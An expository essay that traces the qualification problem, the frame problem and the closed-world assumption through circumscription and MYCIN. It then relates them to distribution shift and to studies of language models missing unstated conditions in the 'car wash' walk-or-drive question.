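# The qualification problem, the frame problem and the closed-world assumption as early accounts of off-distribution failure

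## Background: written rules, trained models and unforeseen situations

The qualification problem, the frame problem and the closed-world assumption come from the branch of artificial intelligence that tried to give computers knowledge as logical statements. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. McCarthy, at Stanford, had named the qualification problem by 1977, the year in which Raymond Reiter, at the University of British Columbia, defined the closed-world assumption. All three concern what happens when a finite list of statements, adequate for the situations its writers had in mind, is applied to one they did not foresee. Most AI systems today contain no such list. Engineers fit them to large amounts of data instead, and when one fails in circumstances unlike those data, researchers usually speak of distribution shift. The older and newer work use different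 mathematics, and comparing them requires some of both.

### What follows from a knowledge base

In 1960 McCarthy proposed a program that would hold its facts mainly as sentences in a logical language and choose its actions by deduction. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, a paper of 1980, described the cycle: the program deduces that it should perform a certain act, performs it, and decides again in the situation that results. The finite set of statements from which such a system draws its conclusions is its knowledge base. A very small one about starting a car, loosely after Tenenberg and Weber, in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, might hold three statements:

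1. If the engine is off and someone turns the key, the engine is running a moment later.
2. The engine is off now.
3. Someone is turning the key now.

It follows that the engine will be running a moment later. A conclusion follows from a knowledge base when it is true in all of the knowledge base's logical models. A logical model is a complete way the world could be that makes every statement in the knowledge base true. Suppose the world consists of four yes-or-no facts: whether the engine is off now, whether someone is turning the key, whether the battery is dead, and whether the engine is running a moment later. These facts allow sixteen combinations. Statements 2 and 3 leave four of them, and statement 1 leaves two. Those two are the logical models, and the engine is running a moment later in both, so the conclusion follows.

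In one of those two logical models, the engine runs even though the battery is dead, which doesn't happen in real cars. Statement 1 is false for cars with dead batteries, but deduction starts from the assumption that the statements are true, so it cannot reveal this error.

An author who notices the gap might add a fourth statement, that if the battery is dead and someone turns the key, the engine is not running a moment later. This rules out the odd logical model and leaves one. The knowledge base now also implies that the battery is not dead, although nobody has checked it. If somebody does check, finds the battery dead and adds that as a fifth statement, no logical model remains. The conclusion that the engine will run still follows, but so does its opposite, because when there are no logical models, every statement counts as true in all of them.

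In ordinary logic, adding statements never invalidates a conclusion. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, called this property monotonicity: if p follows from a set of statements A, and A is part of a larger set B, then p also follows from B. This holds because a new statement can rule out logical models but cannot add any, so whatever was true in all the original models is still true in those that remain.

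People often withdraw a conclusion when they learn a new fact. Reasoning that allows this is called nonmonotonic. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter gives the example of a travel consultant who assumes that a client will leave from Palo Alto, plans the entire trip, and then learns that the client is starting from Los Angeles. The consultant has to give up the assumption and at least the first leg of the plan.

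Writing the exceptions into a rule does not solve the problem within ordinary logic, because a program must then prove that none of them applies before it can use the rule. Reiter's example is the rule that birds fly, except penguins, ostriches and so on. If a program's only information is that Tweety is a bird, it cannot conclude that Tweety flies, because it cannot prove that Tweety is neither a penguin nor an ostrich. Likewise, the rule "if the engine is off, and someone turns the key, and the battery is not dead, and the fuel pump works, then the engine will run" yields no prediction until someone has established every condition.

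The list of exceptions keeps growing. A potato in the tailpipe also stops a car from starting, an example that Thielscher (1996) credits to McCarthy in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*. No sensible driver checks for one. Thielscher adds in a footnote that even a driver who did check could not be sure that nobody had blocked the pipe during the walk round to the front door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces the difficulty to monotonicity, which makes it impossible to express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions.

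Logicians answered with rules that refer to what the knowledge base lacks. In Reiter's formulation, a default has the form "if certain information cannot be deduced from the given knowledge base, then conclude" such-and-such. In the car example, if the engine is off, someone turns the key, and no obstacle can be deduced, we conclude that the engine will run. Adding the fact that the battery is dead removes that conclusion, as it should. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) described one way to implement the "not deducible" condition, in which a program concludes "not P" when every possible proof of P has failed. McCarthy's own method, circumscription, assumes that as few things are abnormal as the stated facts allow.

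Reiter acknowledged two problems with defaults. The first is that the same knowledge base can support different conclusions depending on the order in which a program applies its rules. Given the rules "if A is not provable, conclude B" and "if B is not provable, conclude A", a program that applies the first rule first concludes B, while one that starts with the second concludes A. The second problem is that no general procedure can establish that a statement is unprovable from a sufficiently rich knowledge base, so a system may have no way of finding out whether one of its own defaults applies.

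### Three problems of a finite list

The qualification problem, which McCarthy described under that name in 1977, is that nobody can list all the preconditions for an action to succeed. However long the list is, someone can think of another event that would prevent the action.

McCarthy and Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. In its technical form, it is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate axiom for each combination of action and fact. From 1978 onwards, Daniel Dennett, Jerry Fodor and other philosophers widened it to the question of how a reasoner knows what is relevant.

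*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defines the closed-world assumption as the rule that anything that cannot be proved from the knowledge base is false. The rule lets people who build a knowledge base leave out negative facts, but it assumes that they know everything about the subject and have left no gaps.

These ideas are closely related. McCarthy suspected that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem, but admitted that nobody had fully carried out the reduction. Reiter treated the closed-world rule and the usual default for the frame problem as near mirror images. Under the closed-world rule, a system assumes a fact is false if it can't prove it, and under the frame default, it assumes a fact still holds if it can't prove that the fact has changed. In each case, the conclusion rests on something being absent from the knowledge base, and absence is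 good evidence only if the people who wrote the knowledge base would have included the information had it been true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia considers the technical frame problem more or less solved, meaning that logicians now have workable, compact ways to write "everything else stays as it was". But a compact notation does not supply missing facts. A program with a flawless default rule for cars will still predict that the engine starts if nobody has told it about the potato in the tailpipe.

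### What a test score covers

Tenenberg and Weber proposed replacing the default with a frequency. In their illustration, the car starts 95% of the time when someone turns the key, 70% of the time when the weather is also cold, and 90% of the time when it is cold but the antifreeze is extra strong. Unlike a list of preconditions, such a figure covers every obstacle, including those nobody has thought of. Dead batteries, potatoes in the tailpipe and all other obstacles make up the remaining 5%. The chance of success also falls over repeated attempts, as it should. If the attempts are independent, the chance of two successful starts in a row is about 90%, whereas a default that the car starts each time implies that it always will.

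The figure applies only to the set of occasions from which it was calculated. A reasoner who ignores the cold will use 95% when the correct figure is 70%.

A trained model takes the same step on a far larger scale. It is a function fitted to data, such as an image classifier or a language model, and nobody writes its rules down. Let x be an input, say a photograph, let y be the right answer, "cat" or "dog", and let f be the trained model. Let L(f(x), y) be the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The engineers collect labelled examples, adjust f until its average loss on most of them is low, and then measure the average loss on n examples they have held back:

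(1/n) · [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The test score is informative because we assume that all training and test examples are drawn independently from one probability distribution, P_train(x, y), which gives the probability of each pair of input and answer. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under this assumption, the average loss over a large enough sample approximates the expected loss over the whole distribution. The test score therefore estimates how often f errs on inputs from P_train, but it guarantees nothing about inputs from elsewhere.

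Test error also gives little information about inputs that are rare under P_train. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of ordinary photographs and on every photograph taken in fog, and that one photograph in 10,000 is taken in fog. Its overall error rate is then 2.01%, and a test set of 1,000 photographs has about a 90% chance of containing no foggy ones. On a coast where one photograph in ten is foggy, the same classifier would have an error rate of 11.8%.

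Distribution shift is the general name for such a difference between training and use:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

An input or situation is off-distribution if the training distribution rarely or never produced it. P(x, y) is the product of P(x), the frequency of an input, and P(y|x), the frequency of each answer given that input, so training and deployment can differ in either factor or both.

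- The inputs change, and the right answer for any given input does not. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, give the case of a classifier that learns chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings.
- The class frequencies change, while the members of each class look as they did. A screening model learns from a clinic where half the patients are ill and goes into use in a town where one person in a hundred is.
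- The relation of input to answer changes. A model that forecasts electricity demand from the hour, the temperature and the humidity goes wrong, in an example from Tamang and colleagues, once renewable energy spreads and the same weather no longer goes with the same demand.
- New classes appear. A classifier that has learned only cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox, also an example of theirs.

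Tamang and colleagues group the last two under the name "semantic shift". Keeping them apart is useful because the failures differ. The electricity forecast is still the same kind of number, so new measurements can correct it, but a classifier whose only outputs are "cat" and "dog" cannot label the fox correctly, however well anyone tunes it.

The kinds of shift also overlap. Suppose the screening model correctly flags 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. At the clinic, nine in ten flagged people are ill, but in the town only about one in twelve are. The illness looks the same in both places, but the shift in class frequencies has also changed P(y|x).

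A related defect, underspecification, can be present before any distribution shift occurs. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score alike on held-out test data but behave differently elsewhere.

The failure of a trained model on unfamiliar data resembles the example of the car that will not start. A conclusion can follow validly from a knowledge base whose writers overlooked something, and a model can score well on held-out data that no longer resembles what it meets in use. The formal definitions have little in common, however. A forgotten precondition is a missing statement that somebody could add after the failure, while a distribution shift is a difference between two probability distributions. Neither McCarthy's statement of the qualification problem nor Reiter's closed-world rule mentions probability. This leaves open whether the logicians were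 describing the same failure or one that only resembles it.

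## The river puzzle and MYCIN: conditions nobody wrote down

McCarthy's main example of the qualification problem was a puzzle that AI researchers already used to test search programs. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two people. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat the missionaries there. The task is to get all six across safely.

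The computer scientist Saul Amarel had reduced the puzzle to three digits, which give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The crossing begins at 331 and should end at 000. There are only 32 combinations, some of them fatal to the missionaries, and a program soon finds a route of eleven crossings. McCarthy cared about the earlier step of getting from the English text to the three digits. Translating the text into logic isn't enough, because the text leaves out what a boat is for and the fact that rowing across doesn't change the number of missionaries. McCarthy was willing to suppose that somebody had added all such everyday knowledge to the knowledge base, but Amarel's digits still would not follow.

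### The bridge, the leak and the hawk

In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of his 1980 paper, McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. There is no bridge in the puzzle's text, but the man points out that nothing in it rules one out. He is right, because a world with a bridge upstream makes every sentence of the puzzle true and is therefore one of its logical models. If we exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, or having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two row. When we tell him the intended solution, he objects to that too, because the boat might leak or have no oars. If we add that the boat is sound and has its oars, he says a sea monster might swallow it.

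We could try to end the argument by adding that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it. McCarthy thought this would be cheating. People solve the puzzle without being told this, and he suspected that the only version without loopholes would amount to stating Amarel's digits in English, when he wanted the program to work out those digits itself.

The claim that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action covers two difficulties, and the man at the river exploits both. The first is the length of the list. For a rowboat to be usable, McCarthy notes, the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and must fit each other. Anyone who rows knows this, and a writer could add pages of further conditions. The resulting rule would be more accurate but almost impossible to apply.

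The other difficulty is that some conditions have not occurred to anyone. In 1977 McCarthy imagined a critic who objects that a diesel boat will fail if a passing hawk drops a cow turd on its exhaust stack. *What is common sense?* (1988), McCarthy's notes for a presidential address to an association of AI researchers, has a similar example of a trash can lying on its side. A dog may have knocked it over, or a mischievous child, or a nervous meter reader running from a radio program he mistook for a ferocious dog. McCarthy picked the meter reader because neither he nor his audience had thought of that possibility before, so nobody could already have written a rule about it.

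More memory and a larger staff would help with a long list, but not with the meter reader until somebody mentioned him. The potato in the tailpipe must once have been an obstacle nobody had thought of, and it is now a stock example that anyone writing a knowledge base for cars could include.

Some people suggested to McCarthy that probabilities would solve the problem, since a bridge is unlikely. He replied that the missionaries and cannibals story can hardly have a probability itself, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given the rest of the story. His better argument is that we settle on the ordinary reading of the puzzle before we think of bridges and monsters, and nobody can assign a probability to a possibility they haven't considered. This is an argument against weighing obstacles one at a time. It is weaker against the overall success rate that Tenenberg and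 Weber proposed, which doesn't require anyone to list the obstacles. But a success rate requires a record of many similar attempts, and there is none for this river crossing.

### Circumscription, step by step

McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, lets a program assume that nothing is wrong with the boat unless the facts require otherwise. If the program assumed that nothing exists except what the puzzle mentions, it would rule out the oars as well as the bridge. McCarthy therefore minimised obstacles. He treated a lack of oars as a "something" that may or may not exist, and the program assumes that it doesn't. He expected some philosophers to dislike such entities, and challenged them to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without using any.

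The 1980 paper spoke of things that prevent an action. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, worked mostly with the abnormality of different aspects of things, which he wrote with a predicate *ab*. A simplified knowledge base for one boat, b, might contain three statements:

1. Boat(b): b is a boat.
2. ∀x (Boat(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Usable(x)): every boat that is not abnormal can be used to cross.
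3. ∀x (Leaks(x) → Ab(x)): everything that leaks is abnormal.

Here ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". The statements leave five possibilities for b.

| Logical model | b leaks | b is abnormal | b can be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | no |

The boat, b, can be used in some of these models but not in others, so ordinary deduction can't settle whether it can be used. Circumscription keeps only the models in which as few things as possible are abnormal. That leaves model 1, so the program concludes that the boat can be used.

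The same idea as a formula is:

[A(Ab′, Leaks′, Usable′) ∧ ∀x (Ab′(x) → Ab(x))] → ∀x (Ab(x) → Ab′(x))

- A(Ab, Leaks, Usable) is the knowledge base, with its three statements joined by "and".
- Ab′, Leaks′ and Usable′ are any alternative properties we care to try. A(Ab′, Leaks′, Usable′) is the knowledge base with these in place of the originals, so it is true if the alternatives meet every demand of the three statements.
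- ∀x (Ab′(x) → Ab(x)) means that whatever is abnormal under the alternative was abnormal already. The alternative adds no new abnormal things.
- ∀x (Ab(x) → Ab′(x)) means that whatever is abnormal is also abnormal under the alternative.

Together, these parts mean that no acceptable alternative has fewer abnormal things than Ab. To use the formula, we choose an alternative and check whether it meets the conditions on the left. Let Ab′ and Leaks′ be true of nothing, and let Usable′ be true of every boat. Statement 1 doesn't involve these properties, so it still holds. Statement 2 becomes "every boat is a boat", and statement 3 holds because nothing leaks. The alternative has no abnormal things, so it adds none. Both conditions on the left are therefore true, and the right-hand side follows, which means that anything abnormal is also Ab′. Nothing is Ab′, so b is not abnormal, and by statement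 2 it can be used.

*Circumscription and Implicit Definability* (Doyle, 1985) gives McCarthy's 1980 formula, which has this shape but replaces only the property we want to minimise. The later version lets other properties change with it, which the boat example requires. If Leaks and Usable had to stay fixed, we could compare model 3 only with other models in which b neither leaks nor can be used. There are none, so model 3 would count as minimal too, and the program could no longer conclude that the boat can be used.

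Now suppose somebody adds a fourth statement, Leaks(b). The alternative that worked before fails, because it has nothing leaking. Only models 4 and 5 remain, and b is abnormal in both, so the program withdraws its conclusion. It doesn't conclude that the boat is useless either, since a leaky boat may last for one crossing. An author who wants the stronger conclusion has to add a rule for it. Nobody has had to delete or rewrite anything, which is the advantage over a rule that carries all its exceptions inside it. (Minimising abnormality can give unintended results once actions follow one another in time, as the Yale shooting problem later showed.)

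### Leaks that nobody reports

The formula's only input is the knowledge base. If the boat leaks but nobody has recorded the leak, the three statements and the conclusion stay the same. The program even concludes that the boat doesn't leak, although nobody has checked. Doyle explains that we assume we would know if something were wrong, so we infer from our ignorance of any problem that there isn't one. McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if we have taken all the relevant facts into account, and that circumscription amounts to a conjecture that we have.

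In a puzzle the conjecture is safe, because whoever sets it is supposed to mention anything that matters. McCarthy gives an everyday version in *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of a 1984 lecture. Suppose a customer orders a birdcage, the builder leaves off the top, and the customer refuses to pay. A judge will side with the customer, since birds usually fly. If the builder adds a top and the customer calls it a waste because the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, since the customer should have mentioned that when ordering.

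A real river may have a bridge that nobody mentioned. McCarthy remarked that if six people really came up to us on a riverbank with this problem, we would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis. A program could do the same and look for further facts before acting on its plan, or it could carry out the plan at once. The formula doesn't determine which it should do.

Reporting an obstacle isn't always enough. Suppose a knowledge base for cars has the corresponding default, and somebody enters the fact that there is a potato in the tailpipe. Unless another statement makes a car with a blocked tailpipe abnormal, the minimal models still contain no abnormal car, and the program still predicts that the engine will start. Circumscription therefore handles a long list of exceptions well, since a knowledge base can hold thousands of them and a program need not disprove each one before it acts.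 For an obstacle that nobody has thought of, circumscription only makes it convenient to add the exception afterwards.

### Changing the puzzle

How convenient that place is depends on how the rest of the knowledge base is written. McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, called a way of representing facts elaboration tolerant if people can change it to take account of new circumstances without starting over. English does well by this standard, since everybody understands the new puzzle once they are told "there is a bridge". Amarel's three digits do badly because none of them stands for a bridge.

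McCarthy wrote about twenty variants of the puzzle as a test. He wanted formulations in logic that could accommodate each variant by adding sentences. The results were uneven, as four of the variants show.

- *There is a bridge.* Any number of people can cross, provided that two can cross at once. Sentences about the bridge can simply join the others, and the boat can stay.
- *There is an oar on each bank.* One person can row with one oar, but two people need both. A cannibal can fetch the second oar, which brings back the original puzzle. A single added sentence covers this, making a crossing abnormal when the group outnumbers the oars in the boat. McCarthy found it a bit ad hoc, because if a later change let the boat carry three people, the sentence would demand three oars.
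- *There are four missionaries and four cannibals.* The puzzle now has no solution. In ordinary logic "there are four" contradicts "there are three", so somebody has to go into the formulas and replace the right threes.
- *One of the missionaries is Jesus Christ.* Four of each can cross, since he can walk on water. McCarthy could get this result by rewriting the rule about the boat's capacity so that it didn't count Jesus, but only an editor who knows exactly how that rule is written can make such a change. He called it "education by brain surgery". He also tried a pure addition, that any group able to cross can still cross if Jesus joins it, and thought that this was a cheat too, because it left out the walking on water.

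Understanding a variant is easier than solving it. McCarthy first wrote that if the boat holds three, four missionaries and four cannibals can cross but five of each cannot. Joohyung Lee showed that five of each can, and a 2003 note records the correction.

The oar sentence adds a precondition without changing the old rules, which is the kind of addition the qualification problem requires. Abnormality makes this possible. McCarthy claimed little more than this. He wrote that he did not know how to produce a formulation that tolerated most of his list, and he regarded the list as a challenge to anyone who claimed to have one. Researchers now give language models altered river puzzles in plain English.

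### MYCIN and the cholera patient

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It prompted the physician for the patient's age, symptoms, laboratory results and suspected organisms, and then recommended antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of rules, each with a pattern and an action. When a rule's pattern matched the facts the physician had entered, the program carried out the action.

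In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) gave the example of a physician telling MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely be dead of cholera long before then. Cholera causes severe diarrhoea and kills by dehydration, and MYCIN's advice treated neither.

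The advice works only if the patient survives long enough for the drug to act. This condition is ordinary, unlike the hawk, and any physician would know it. MYCIN's developers had been writing about other infections and left it out. They could not have added it with a single extra sentence, because the program had no terms for illness or death, although it could hold information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. MYCIN did attach measures of uncertainty to its diagnoses, but these would not have helped here because the physician had already supplied the correct diagnosis.

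MYCIN produced a normal-looking prescription for cholera, but it did not do so for a bacterium missing from its vocabulary. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and when a physician typed in the name of a new organism, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". That reply was unhelpful, but the physician at least knew from it to look elsewhere.

MYCIN had done very well in a careful test five years before McCarthy's criticism. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used the records of ten patients with infectious meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked diagnostically difficult cases, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student)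 prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all hundred prescriptions. They read the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each specialist first recommended their own treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

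| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases (of 10) in which at least five specialists accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Fellow in infectious diseases | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
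| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, though only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a later account by the MYCIN team, calculated that two judges would agree on whether a treatment was acceptable only 59% of the time. With ten patients and judges who disagreed this often, the ranking at the top means little, but the scores do support the claim that MYCIN chose drugs about as well as Stanford's specialists. In the three cases where its treatment did not get majority approval, MYCIN had prescribed penicillin alone, and many judges wanted a second drug or a different pair.

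The most telling case is tuberculous meningitis, for which five of the nine human prescriptions contained no effective drug. MYCIN's prescription contained one. Yu and colleagues mention a subtle clue, a week of headaches and other neurological symptoms before the patient came to hospital, and quote a maxim among physicians, "One has to think of the disease to recognize it." They wrote that a rare disease stays in the program's memory once somebody has entered it. MYCIN could therefore be more reliable than people on conditions that its developers had written down, however many there were.

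The test could not have exposed the problem with the cholera advice, because all ten patients had meningitis and the judges rated only the choice of antimicrobial drugs. Even if a cholera patient had been included, a judge might well have accepted tetracycline, because the form had no question about what else the patient needed. A thousand more meningitis cases would have made the 65% estimate more precise but still would not have exposed the problem.

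The MYCIN team saw the test as an intermediate step. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine stages in developing such a program. The fourth is a structured test of its decisions, the fifth is a trial with the intended users, and the sixth is an extended period of service in a real setting, where new difficulties might appear. The team wrote that essentially none of these programs, known as expert systems, had been formally assessed even at the fifth stage.

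MYCIN never went into routine use. When McCarthy asked experts whether it would be right to sell it to doctors for their own computers, some said yes, as long as somebody kept its knowledge up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable, because it could not tell when a case was beyond its abilities. McCarthy was less severe than his example suggests. He expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and to look up the treatment elsewhere. When asked about this after the lecture, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own.

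## The car wash question: unstated conditions and language models

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, as Jo reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

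The question doesn't state this condition, but anyone listing what a car wash requires would include it. In that respect, it resembles the needs of MYCIN's cholera patient more than the hawk over the exhaust stack. However, MYCIN lacked the necessary knowledge, while a language model is trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it about cars, and may contain the relevant fact but still fail to apply it.

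A few years earlier, researchers attributed more of the problem to missing data. In *PInKS*, Qasemi, Khanna and colleagues (2022) called reasoning with preconditions an open problem for language models. They searched large text collections for words such as "unless" and "only if", and extracted 113,395 pairs of an action and a condition to train on, for example, that pears will rot if nobody refrigerates them. This method finds only conditions that people write down, and few people would write that a car wash cleans your car only if you bring it.

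In February 2026, Wunderlich repeated the question with 53 models through the software company Opper. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. Posting as felix089, he reported in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose "drive" on a single run. When he ran every model ten times, only five of those 11 chose "drive" consistently, and GPT-5 did so in seven of its ten runs.

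Some readers objected that the wording is a trick, because asking whether to walk implies that walking would work, and the question never says where the car is. Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, gave the same forced choice to 10,000 people for Opper, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive. The wording evidently misleads some people, but only 21% of the models had chosen correctly on the single run.

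### Giving the model the missing fact

Jo set the car wash 100 metres away and looked for instructions that would correct the error in one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each version of the prompt twenty times.

| Instructions before the question | Answers recommending driving, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A role ("expert advisor") | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 |
| Role and STAR steps | 17 |
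| Role, STAR steps and facts about the user | 19 |
| All of these and some further background | 20 |

The facts were that the user, Sarah, was at home and that her 2022 Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. These facts make the problem almost explicit, yet only six answers recommended driving. STAR, a method for answering job interview questions, worked far better without supplying any new facts. It makes the model describe the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order.

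Jo's explanation is that a language model produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before. Once the model has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, "drive" follows naturally. All 17 successful answers stated the task as moving the car, and the three failures stated it as moving the person. This fits the explanation, though a model that was already likely to answer "drive" might also word the task that way.

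After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. With no other instructions, the model then corrected itself in 19 of 20 runs. Jo acknowledges that the question is leading, but the model could at least use the unstated condition once the question pointed to it.

The STAR result did not hold with a longer prompt. For *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. With the original ten-line prompt, the new model recommended driving in all 100 runs. Jo then used the prompt from an interview-coaching product, which had the same STAR steps among more than 60 lines of instructions. The model recommended driving in none of twenty runs with one job candidate's profile, and in six of twenty with another's.

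Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to answer before it reasons. One answer from a separate manual test began "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. That answer wasn't typical of the scored runs, where none of the twenty answers with the first profile mentioned the condition and only seven did with the second. The long prompt also told the model that it was a candidate in a job interview, where a question about a car wash is rather odd. Jo tested no prompts of intermediate length.

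Both experiments tested one question on one family of models. A score of 17 out of 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 62% to 97%. In the second study, Jo also ran the model without extended thinking, a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering.

### Distance against purpose

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the distance and the purpose of the trip combine. They used seven open-weight models, which researchers can run themselves, so they could read off the exact probability of each answer. Their score for a trip of distance d is

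s(d) = log p("walk") − log p("drive")

A positive score favours walking. At 2.2, for instance, "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive".

They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. If it were only one influence among others, the two curves would have a similar shape, with the car wash curve lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

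s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, with δ below zero

The second pattern appeared in all seven models. Four of them show the range.

| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m | Score for car wash, 10 m | Favours driving to coffee from | Favours driving to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
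| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

For Qwen3-32B, the odds in favour of walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away are about 4,400 to 1. Changing the errand to washing the car cuts them to about 130 to 1. The purpose has a large effect in the right direction, but the short distance outweighs it. Li and colleagues also blanked out, softened or reversed parts of the question. Altering the distance in these ways moved every model towards driving, while altering the purpose had smaller effects in no consistent direction.

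GPT-OSS-120B was the only model of the seven to prefer driving to a car wash 100 metres away. Its curve has the same shape as the others', but it has little preference for walking even when the coffee is 10 metres away, so a modest shift toward driving is enough for the right answer.

The evidence that the car wash curve is not flat is stronger than the evidence about what causes the shift. The car wash question contains the word "car" and the coffee question doesn't, which alone might make "drive" more probable, even if the model doesn't represent the need to bring the car. The scores also reflect an immediate choice, since the models wrote no reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which it would be unlikely to recommend after reasoning about the question.

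The same researchers gave 14 models 142 everyday questions with an unstated condition, and sampled ten written answers to each. The models averaged 84.2% overall, but only 61.5% on questions like the car wash one, where some object has to be at the destination. GPT-OSS-120B, which had answered the car wash question correctly, came last overall with 70.6%.

### Conditions applied where they don't hold

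A model that always recommended driving would also pass the car wash test. To detect this, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a hundred pairs of short scenarios that differ by a word or two. In one version an unstated condition rules out the tempting option. In the other a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes the condition and makes the tempting option right. They call their measure selectivity:

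S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often a model chooses the option that respects the condition when the condition applies, and p_R is how often it chooses the same option when the condition is absent. A model that always drives scores 1 − 1 = 0. The table gives results for five of the ten models, as their developers served them in July 2026. S is calculated from unrounded figures.

| | p_A | p_R | S |
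|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

All ten models applied conditions that were absent more often than they missed conditions that were present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, but in 19 of the hundred scenarios it usually still chose the cautious option when the reason for caution was gone. The car wash type remained the hardest to get right when the condition applied, with an average p_A of 0.73, compared with at least 0.92 for every other type. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

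The selection process for CORE-100 also partly addresses the objection about trick wording. Five people rated each version of a scenario, and Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the answer and the wording seemed natural enough. The car wash scenario was one of fifteen that failed these checks even after a rewrite, so the results don't depend on it. The human scores in the table are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios.

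The qualification problem suggests an obvious remedy: have the model list the necessary conditions before it answers. Li and colleagues tried this on four models, and it didn't reliably improve selectivity in any of them. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse because it applied absent conditions more often. Of the twelve combinations of model and prompt in their main analysis, only one produced a gain that survived statistical correction, and that gain was small. These results also cast doubt on Jo's much larger gain from STAR. Driving was always the right answer in Jo's experiment, so its scores can't distinguish closer attention to the car from a general preference for driving.

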